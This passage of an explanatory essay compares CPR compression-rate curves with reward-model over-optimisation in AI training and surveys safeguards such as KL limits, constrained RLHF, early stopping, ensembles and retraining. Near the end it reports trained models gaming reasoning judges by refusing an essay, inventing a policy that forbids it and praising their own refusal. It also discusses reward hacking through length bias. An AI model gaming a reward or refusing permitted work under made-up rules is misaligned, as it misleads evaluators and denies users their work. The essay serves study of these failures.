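| What sets the peak | How fast the heart fills, and how much depth rescuers lose at speed | Where the reward model's errors lie, and how the search reaches them |
| How the decline would come about | Less blood per push and less time for coronary flow | Answers that the reward model overrates become common |
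| How well studies show it | Conflicting observational studies, no survival trial above 120 a minute | Experiments that vary the pressure directly, mostly scored by a gold model |

### What a point on each curve stands for

A rescuer who speeds up from 110 to 130 compressions a minute is doing the same thing faster. One number describes the change, or four if depth, recoil and pauses change too.

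Each point on the reward curve is a different policy, which assigns a probability to every answer the model might give to every prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^1410 possible 300-token answers to a single prompt. KL distance reduces the changes in all those probabilities to one number. A vast number of policies lie 10 nats from the starting model, and some are excellent, some are terrible and some differ only in phrasing. The curve shows the quality of the few that one search found using one reward model.

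Anyone can follow the instruction "compress at 110 a minute", but "train to 10 nats" means little unless the reward model and training method are also specified.

The curves also differ at zero. A patient who receives no compressions will almost certainly die. With no optimisation, the developer still has the starting model, which may already be quite useful, so training can produce a worse result than doing nothing.

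### The case for the template

The curves share more than a shape, because in both fields people learned a relationship within a limited range and then moved outside it. Much of the early CPR data came from slow compressions, and a reward model learns from the answers of a lightly trained language model. Each decline beyond the familiar range has a plausible explanation. At faster compression rates the heart has less time to fill, and the reward model has to score answers unlike any it was trained on. In practice, rescuers have also exceeded the CPR target, some of them while a screen in front of them showed the rate.

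Even the algebra can match. Suppose that the volume of blood each compression moves falls in a straight line as the rate *r* rises. Then

flow = r(a − br)

This is the best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), with different letters. The first factor is the amount of effort, and the bracket is the return per unit of effort. Both curves peak where that return has fallen to half its starting value. If blood flow peaks at 120 compressions a minute, compressing at 140 reduces it by about 3%. A developer who overshoots the best *d* by the same proportion also loses about 3% of the gain.

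A small overshoot makes little difference near the peak of any smooth curve, so developers don't need CPR to learn this. The straight-line fall in volume is also an assumption that nobody has confirmed in patients.

KL distance can behave rather like a single control setting, which also helps the comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers tried KL penalties of several strengths. The penalty made the gold reward settle earlier, but the gold reward at any given KL distance was about the same with or without it. So for one method and one proxy, the distance predicted quality. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

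### The case against it

The compression rate is an input to CPR, whereas a reward is a judgement of the result. An ambulance service could turn the rate into a score by grading crews on it, much as the Birmingham assessors graded their students. But the score would only show whether a crew stayed within a range, so a crew couldn't earn extra marks by finding a clever way to compress at 110 a minute.

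Training against a reward finds ingenious ways to score well. Wahi gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Reinforcement learning can make the model wordier, best-of-n can keep the wordiest answers, and someone revising the model's prompt can add an instruction to elaborate. All three methods can exploit the flaw without anyone having to recognise it, because keeping whatever scores well is enough. Nothing in CPR searches for flaws in a compression rate in this way.

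The curves also differ in whether the method used affects where the peak falls. The best compression rate may vary with the patient's size or the rescuer's stamina, but not with how the rescuer keeps time. At the same rate and depth, a patient gets the same blood flow whether the rescuer follows a metronome or counts aloud. Reinforcement learning, however, reaches the peak of the reward curve at a much greater KL distance than best-of-n does.

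Developers can even move the peak during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considers what happens if they divide training into *k* equal stretches and train a new reward model on fresh human feedback for each. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *k* times its original *d* and *k* times its original height. Two rounds would therefore double the best *d* and quadruple the best KL distance. The assumptions are strong, and the formula must fail once the rounds become very short. Still, CPR has no comparable effect, since a new metronome could not move a patient's best rate from 110 to 220 compressions per minute.

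The case against using one curve as a model for the other is stronger if the aim is to find a shared mechanism. Both curves may reflect a relationship that fails outside its usual range, but only the reward curve involves a process that selects for those failures.

### ROSC and carbon dioxide as proxies

In CPR, end-tidal CO2 and ROSC are much better described as proxies for survival than the compression rate is. Both are results that doctors measure because survival, the outcome they want, comes later. A team can watch CO2 during a resuscitation and change what it is doing to raise the reading. ROSC is common enough to study in a fairly small trial, which is probably one reason Hwang and colleagues made it their main outcome.

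A higher CO2 reading or a restarted heart doesn't always mean the patient has benefited. Giving fewer breaths tends to raise the reading, so a team that cared only about the reading could raise it this way without moving any more blood. A heart can also restart in a patient who never wakes up.

On this view, the compression rate is one of several actions a team can choose, CO2 or ROSC takes the place of the reward, and survival with good brain function is the true objective. The experiment on young pigs fits this comparison best, because aiming for a higher CO2 reading was associated with a poorer blood supply to the heart muscle.

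If ROSC and CO2 are misleading proxies for survival, they should peak at different compression rates from survival itself. In observational studies, ROSC and survival do peak at different rates, but the data come from different patients, so the Korean trial is a fairer test.

In that trial, average CO2 was 2 mmHg higher at 120 compressions a minute than at 100, while one-month survival was about six percentage points lower. Over-optimising CO2 would produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant. The published averages and spreads give a 95% interval for the CO2 difference of about 2.5 mmHg lower to 6.5 mmHg higher. If the rate affected neither outcome, chance alone would produce higher CO2 with lower survival up to a quarter of the time.

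CO2 was measured in only 184 of the 292 patients, and each average came from only five breaths taken five minutes into the resuscitation. Hwang and colleagues doubted that the 2 mmHg gain in Kern's earlier comparison of 80 and 120 compressions a minute would change anyone's outcome, and the same doubt applies to the gain in their own trial.

ROSC gives even less support to the idea, because in this trial it leaned towards 100 a minute, as survival did.

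In a study included by Smith and colleagues, Sainio and colleagues (2015) compared blood pressure at several combinations of compression rate and depth with blood pressure during compressions that were both slower than 100 a minute and shallower than 5 cm. Almost every other combination made a systolic pressure above 85 mmHg more likely. In the femoral artery, in the groin, a diastolic pressure above 30 mmHg became less likely at every rate of 100 or more, whatever the depth. Faster compressions therefore looked better when judged by systolic pressure but not by femoral diastolic pressure. However, the femoral readings came from only 24 patients, and in 15 patients with readings from the wrist, diastolic pressure mostly improved too.

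CPR probably has misleading proxies, but nobody has measured a dose-response curve for one in patients. Measuring one would mean aiming for higher and higher CO2 readings and counting the survivors at each level.

### Answer length as a setting

Some quantities in AI resemble a compression rate more closely than the reward does. One is answer length, which a user can request and anyone can count. An answer can be too short to be useful or so long that the reader gives up.

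*Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined the short end of the curve by testing five models with and without information that the user preferred short answers. With it, the typical answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical points it included fell from 88% to 70%. GPT-6 Luna's answers were already brief. They shrank from 162 words to 108, and the share fell only from 97% to 94%. Length did not explain all of Gemini's loss, because the model left out more critical points when it had the preference information, even among answers of the same length.

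At the other end, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) uses questions that are best answered briefly and measures how far models exceed a minimal sufficient answer. It cites evidence that people prefer simple explanations for simple events and want complex ones only when the subject requires them. The best length therefore depends on the question, so no range could suit every answer the way 100 to 120 compressions a minute is meant to suit every adult.

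Human ratings clearly rise with answer length but show no clear peak. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more points, the largest figure among the 12 features they measured. When people later compared two answers from the same model, the figure was only 1.84.

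We can't tell from these data where length becomes excessive. Chen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the word count, and a straight line has no peak. The typical answer was also only 57 words, so most ratings probably came from the range where more detail helps. An automatic search, which missed most requests for longer or shorter answers, found that at least 24% of participants asked for a longer answer at some point and at least 7% for a shorter one.

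*PARIKSHA* (2024) came closer to finding a limit. People tended to choose the longer of two answers, and this tendency grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that very long answers contained gibberish because the models were weak in some of the languages tested, so people may have been rejecting the gibberish rather than the length.

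Length is as hard to separate from quality as compression rate is from depth. In 99.3% of the expert comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also, by the test's design, the better one. The researchers then produced longer versions of the weaker answers, but could not be sure they had changed only the length. *MemUse* (2026) suggests that length does not have one fixed effect. When users referred to earlier topics, long generic answers went with lower satisfaction, while long specific ones still helped.

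Human preference is itself a proxy. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 choices by clinicians between pairs of medical answers. Length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. Even a perfect curve of preference against length could therefore peak at a different length from the one best for patients, just as ROSC might peak at a different compression rate from survival.

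### Length of reasoning and accuracy

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On problems with a known solution, researchers can plot accuracy against the length of this reasoning without a reward model or a human judge. That plot is probably the closest AI equivalent to a plot of survival against compression rate.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, trained small GPT-2 models to add strings of numbers and controlled how many additions each step contained. A problem with 24 additions could take 24 steps of one addition or eight steps of three. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew, and it peaked at a higher number of steps for harder problems. Large steps are hard to get right, but splitting a problem into many small ones gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right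 98% of the time will complete five in a row 90% of the time, but 24 in a row only 62% of the time.

On problems with 24 additions, accuracy was 96% with five steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. The last drop is larger than the paper's theory predicts. In that theory, steps with less arithmetic are easier, so 24 small steps should succeed at least as often as two runs of 12 larger ones, which is 0.89 × 0.89, or 79%. Perhaps the model also fails to keep track of its position in a long chain.

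Wu and colleagues then tested ready-made Qwen2.5 models, giving each one 30 hard competition problems and collecting 60 solutions of varying length per problem. The best length was 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 for the one with 72 billion. The larger model was up to 40 percentage points more accurate at its best length than at its longest. Some of that gap is probably luck, as with Duval's best compression rate, because the researchers picked the best length after seeing the results.

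Many other studies only record how long a model happened to reason, so they have the same weakness as the observational studies of CPR. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted solutions to mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best groups, which were fairly short, and 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest group, a few points below its peak. The researchers think R1's long solutions are a sign that it is already struggling. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which found an inverted U in a small fact-checking model, also warns that length is not the cause, because harder cases need longer reasoning.

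Comparing several attempts at the same problem controls for difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this and found that the shortest attempts were up to 34.5 percentage points more accurate than the longest. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) adjusted for each problem's range of lengths and still found a rise and fall in accuracy in two other models, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. Even so, an early error may be what makes an attempt long, since a model may write a great deal while trying to recover from it.

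Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used both approaches in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the controlled version, they asked each model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the natural version, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. In one set of 2,500 questions, up to five irrelevant statements involving numbers came before a question such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has.

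In both versions, Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only when it chose how long to reason. Confusion could have caused R1's long reasoning, so the Opus 4 result is better evidence that longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy. It isn't conclusive, because asking a model to reason for longer could also change how it reasons, just as a rescuer who pushes faster may push less deeply.

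The decline was far from universal. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with a larger reasoning budget when the distractors were code. On logic puzzles with a set budget, Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered. Accuracy did not decline on standard arithmetic tests, whereas Gema and colleagues had designed their new tasks to look for a decline. When the models had to predict students' grades, giving them a few examples mostly removed the problem.

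*s1* (2025) also varied the amount of reasoning deliberately, and found that accuracy eventually levelled off or the methods ran into practical limits. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* found that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy in some domains and that the best range of lengths differs by domain. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the best lengths for current models may be quite different.

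The curve for reasoning length therefore resembles the one for compression rate in both its shape and its uncertainties. It sometimes peaks and sometimes plateaus, and observational data exaggerate the harm of long reasoning if failing makes the reasoning longer. However, AI researchers can test the effect more easily because they can set the length themselves and repeat the test thousands of times.

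### When training chooses the length

An inverted U does not by itself lead to over-optimisation, because more optimisation brings a setting closer to the peak when the reward is the true objective. Wu and colleagues took a model that used five reasoning lengths equally often and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Over 40 training steps of reinforcement learning, it increasingly chose the five-step solutions, which were the most accurate. Wu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of this training, that the model settles on the best length available.

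The result is different when the reward favours length too much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* mentions that, in other experiments, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. There was a best length there too, but training pushed answers past it because the score kept rising.

Developers could cap the length of responses, but this would do less than a cap on compression rate. A rescuer who stays at 120 compressions a minute is no longer going too fast, but training that can no longer raise the reward through length will reinforce other features that the reward model overrates, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes. The paper also cites two attempts to remove length bias from reward models that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

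## Which safeguards carry over from CPR to AI training

A cap on answer length works less well than a cap on compression rate, but CPR has other safeguards. Guidelines set a target for each component of compressions, monitors show how the patient is responding, and experts revise their advice as evidence accumulates. AI researchers have tested a counterpart to each.

### A ceiling on the dose

The obvious counterpart to a limit of 120 compressions a minute is a limit on KL distance from the starting model. The usual KL penalty discourages distance but doesn't cap it. Training settles where moving further would increase the penalty by more than the reward. If the reward model wildly overrates some kind of answer, the trained model can still move a long way to reach it.

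Developers can turn the price into an approximate ceiling by adjusting it during training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, describe a common way to do this. The algorithm regularly compares the KL distance with a target and replaces the penalty's weight β with

β × (1 + η × e)

Here *e* is the relative overshoot, (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2, and η sets the speed of adjustment. If η is 0.1 and the distance is 10% above its target, β rises by 1%, and it keeps rising until the distance falls back to the target.

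A ceiling can prevent a decline, but it doesn't seem to improve the optimisation itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the KL penalty affected the gold reward only in the way early stopping would. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, so a developer who looked only at the proxy would have thought it had helped. The algorithm used in the experiments also limits how far the model can move in each update. This limit seemed to reduce over-optimisation more than the explicit penalty did, though the researchers did not know why.

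A KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026). *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty did not prevent reward hacking when small judge models supplied the reward. The penalty can also slow training, and some developers now leave it out when a simple rule checks the answers (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

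Ackermann and colleagues propose penalising steepness in the reward instead of distance from the starting model. If a reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, it is probably wrong about at least one of them, so a narrow spike in the reward is a likely sign of error. Their method, gradient regularisation, measures how sharply the expected reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly, and steers training towards flatter regions. It outperformed a KL penalty in tests with a learned reward model, rule-based rewards and a language model as the judge. But they do not show that it avoids flat regions where the reward is wrong. For example, a reward model that slightly overrates every confident answer might never produce a spike.

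A KL ceiling also has no standard value. The guideline's limit of 120 compressions per minute applies to every adult, whereas the best KL budget depends on the method. Aouad and colleagues argue that it should also grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

### A range for each component

CPR guidelines set separate targets for rate and depth because a rescuer can get one right and the other wrong. AI developers often add several rewards together, and each may stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find those points and train a model without exceeding them.

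Researchers trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One, METEOR, measures how closely a reply matches the wording of the real reply in the transcript. The other checks whether the two replies have the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a proxy for true quality, the researchers used the average of six other automatic measures, covering wording and variety.

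When they trained a model on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They call the reward's value when quality peaked its proxy point. They then plotted quality against both rewards together, fitted a smooth surface and looked for its highest point, much as Duval and colleagues looked for the best combination of compression rate and depth. The proxy points found this way differed from the separate ones, so the best value of one reward depended on the other.

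Duval's team could not go back and treat patients at 107 compressions a minute and a depth of 4.7 cm, but Moskovitz and colleagues could train new models to reach the highest point on their surface. Those models did better than models that aimed for the two separate peaks.

Their training method keeps the model close to its starting point while bringing each reward to its target. It maximises roughly

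−KL + μ₁(r₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(r₂ − θ₂)

where *r* is the average reward, θ is its proxy point and μ is a weight that the algorithm keeps adjusting. In each round, the model writes a batch of replies, both rewards score them, and the algorithm updates the model using the current weights. It then raises the weight of any reward below its target and lowers the weight of any reward above it. With the intent target at 0.48, an average score of 0.44 raises the weight and 0.50 lowers it. If a reward stays too high for long enough, its weight becomes negative, and training pushes the reward back down.

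A second version treated the targets as minimums. The weight of a reward could fall to zero but not below, so nothing pushed the reward back once it passed its target. The intent score drifted above its proxy point, which may be why this version did slightly worse than the first. The feedback device in Seoul was similarly one-sided, since it beeped at slow compressions but not at fast ones.

Both versions beat ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights, even though the researchers gave each approach the same number of preliminary runs to find good settings. The first version also held up better when they trained three times as long. Quality levelled off too soon when the targets were 10% lower and declined when they were 10% higher. This doesn't necessarily make the method fragile, because 10% is a large error here. When the researchers trained on intent alone, its score ranged only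 from about 0.44 to 0.50, so a tenth of 0.48 covers most of that range.

This is the closest match to a CPR safeguard, and it worked, but in very favourable conditions. The researchers deliberately chose a quality measure that rises and then falls as each reward increases. They also used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and only two rewards, which are easy to plot. Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. A search that adjusts the targets within a single run of twice the usual length also performed well. However, few pairs of targets were workable, so the search may have started near a good one.

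*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model. It trains against that model several times, compares the results with a gold model, and uses the most cautious of the proxy points found. Choosing the most cautious point makes sense if going too far does more harm than stopping early.

### Watching the patient

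A resuscitation team can watch the patient's carbon dioxide and blood pressure instead of relying only on a target compression rate. AI developers can likewise pause training at intervals to test the model on something that isn't part of its reward. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) automates this for companies that run many training jobs on shared computers. If a job's test score falls at two checks in a row, the system stops the job and keeps the best version saved so far.

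The rule was tested on simulated training curves. In 60% of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest it kept rising, apart from noise. The rule caught 99.3% of the runs that declined and wrongly stopped 1.5% of those that didn't.

Simpler rules did much worse. Stopping every RLHF run 65% of the way through caught all the declining runs but cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss levelled off missed more than half of the declining runs, because the loss looked much the same whether or not quality was falling.

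The low false-positive rate depends on accurate tests. Zhang and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the noise in each score and simulated declines ranging from 0.10 to 0.30.

| Noise in each score | Healthy runs stopped by mistake | Declining runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 2.9% | 97.6% |
| 0.05 | 7.2% | 88.9% |
| 0.08 | 11.6% | 77.4% |
| 0.12 | 14.0% | 69.6% |

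Real training could be harder to judge, because quality sometimes levels off, as it did in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. On a perfectly flat curve, only noise moves the scores, so any three in a row have a one in six chance of descending. Over six checks, the rule would stop such a run about half the time. Stopping does little damage if the plateau is permanent, since the system keeps the best version, but it would be a mistake if the model was about to improve again. The simulator had no healthy runs that levelled off for long stretches and then improved, and Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is one on records of real training.

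More frequent checks help mainly by saving computing time. Checking after every 5% of training instead of every 15% raised the rule's savings from about 10% of the planned computing time to 24%. Late detection does less harm in AI training than in CPR, because a developer can go back to the version from before the decline, while a resuscitation team can't return to the minute when the patient was doing best.

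### Several measures at once

In young pigs, CPR that aimed for high carbon dioxide readings was associated with poor blood supply to the heart muscle, which a blood pressure reading could reveal. A second measure helps when it fails in different circumstances from the first. AI researchers have tried to get the same benefit from an ensemble, a group of reward models that jointly score each answer.

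Developers can score each answer with several reward models and average the scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest one. Suppose three reward models give an honest answer 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and a flattering answer 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The flattering answer ranks higher if only the first model is used, the two answers tie on average, and the honest answer ranks higher if the lowest score is used. If all three models overrate flattery, neither method helps.

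Statistics puts a limit on what averaging can do. If each of *k* models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Reward models that learn from the same comparisons are likely to make similar errors, so adding more of them soon helps very little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the typical error by only 23%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by 29%.

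Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles using a gold model as the judge. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, call that paper's gains from plain averaging limited but consider ensembles promising when combined with more cautious optimisation. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because the members often share systematic errors.

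Wolf and colleagues also averaged reward models from successive rounds of training, but this did not significantly improve on using the latest model alone. Ensembles did better when each member had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. To get the kind of benefit that blood pressure adds to carbon dioxide readings in CPR, a developer should probably try a different kind of measure, such as a factual check alongside a preference score, before adding another reward model of the same kind.

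### Updated guidelines

CPR guideline writers revise their advice when new evidence arrives, and AI developers can similarly retrain a reward model on new comparisons of the language model's current answers. This addresses the main cause of over-optimisation, because the reward model learns about the unfamiliar answers that training has produced.

Wolf and colleagues repeated the process four times with a language model of 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model compared new answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model and optimised against it. After the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances. But the improvements faded after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained with every setting they tried.

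The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round, which gave the last reward model four times as much data as the first. Fresh data also helped without a larger total, since reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons still improved substantially on the first round's model.

The starting point of each round mattered even more. Restarting from the original language model was the most reliable choice. Models continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. This casts some doubt on the calculation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in which *k* rounds move the peak to *k* times its original distance, because that calculation depends on each round adding to the distance covered by the last. It doesn't directly refute the calculation, which divides training into short stages, whereas Wolf and colleagues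 trained for 6,000 steps in every round and often went past the peak. Developers who want to build on the previous round should probably stop that round early.

Retraining also worked poorly in a more recent test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) listed the tricks that a language model had used to raise its reward, then trained a new reward model on pairs in which the worse answer used at least one of those tricks. During optimisation against the new reward model, scores on a separate benchmark still rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the tricks were new. The paper favours looking for new tricks during training and penalising each as it appears, which avoids retraining the reward model or starting again.

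A language model in training adapts to each new reward model, which is a major difference from medicine. A new CPR guideline may change how rescuers behave, but patients' hearts don't adapt to get around it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the language model and the reward model can settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

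### When one flaw replaces another

Many defences against reward hacking target a known flaw. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that existing methods typically either require developers to know which misleading features to look for or make a single repair without checking what happens later in training.

Capping one feature of a model's answers can make training change the others more. Suppose a reward gives equal weight to quality, length and confidence, which vary independently among the starting model's answers, each following a bell curve. With a budget of 6 nats, ideal training raises each feature by 2 standard deviations. If the developer stops length from changing but keeps the same budget, quality and confidence each rise by about 2.4 standard deviations. The cap removes the excess length and quality improves, but the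 answers also become more overconfident. Cutting the budget to 4 nats at the same time would keep the rises in quality and confidence at 2 standard deviations.

In real reward models, the features are also correlated, which makes the result harder to predict. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a correction for one bias that made a language model overconfident. The model's factual accuracy fell when it answered in its own words but held steady on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who used only the multiple-choice test would have missed the drop.

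Tests of the reward model can miss it too. Developers often check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but training then moves the language model towards different ones. A real improvement, a shift to another flaw and an overcorrection that lowers quality can all score the same on the fixed set. To tell them apart, developers need to train a model with the corrected reward and examine what it writes.

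### When nobody can check the answer

Most of these safeguards depend on a trusted measure of quality. Proxy points are where true quality peaks, and EvalStop needs a test score that falls when the model gets worse. If the trusted measure shares the reward's weaknesses, it may keep rising along with the reward.

That happened in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. They used a 120-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The first kind produced the usual pattern, in which the reward rose to its maximum while the gold score eventually fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

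With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, and it rose much faster after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. The answers showed that these high scores were misleading. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, one model refused, invented a policy that forbade such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the judge still failed to detect it.

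The trick also worked on another OpenAI judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave this 8-billion-parameter model 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A rule that stops training after two consecutive drops in score would have let the training continue, and adding GPT-4.1 as a second judge might not have helped much.

People noticed the problem easily because a refusal is obviously not an essay. A subtle error in a long legal analysis, or a flaw in a plausible research plan that takes years to appear, would be much harder to notice. For many tasks like these, a developer has only the opinion of another model or a person, either of which may be wrong. CPR researchers can count who survived, although they need thousands of patients to learn anything from the count.
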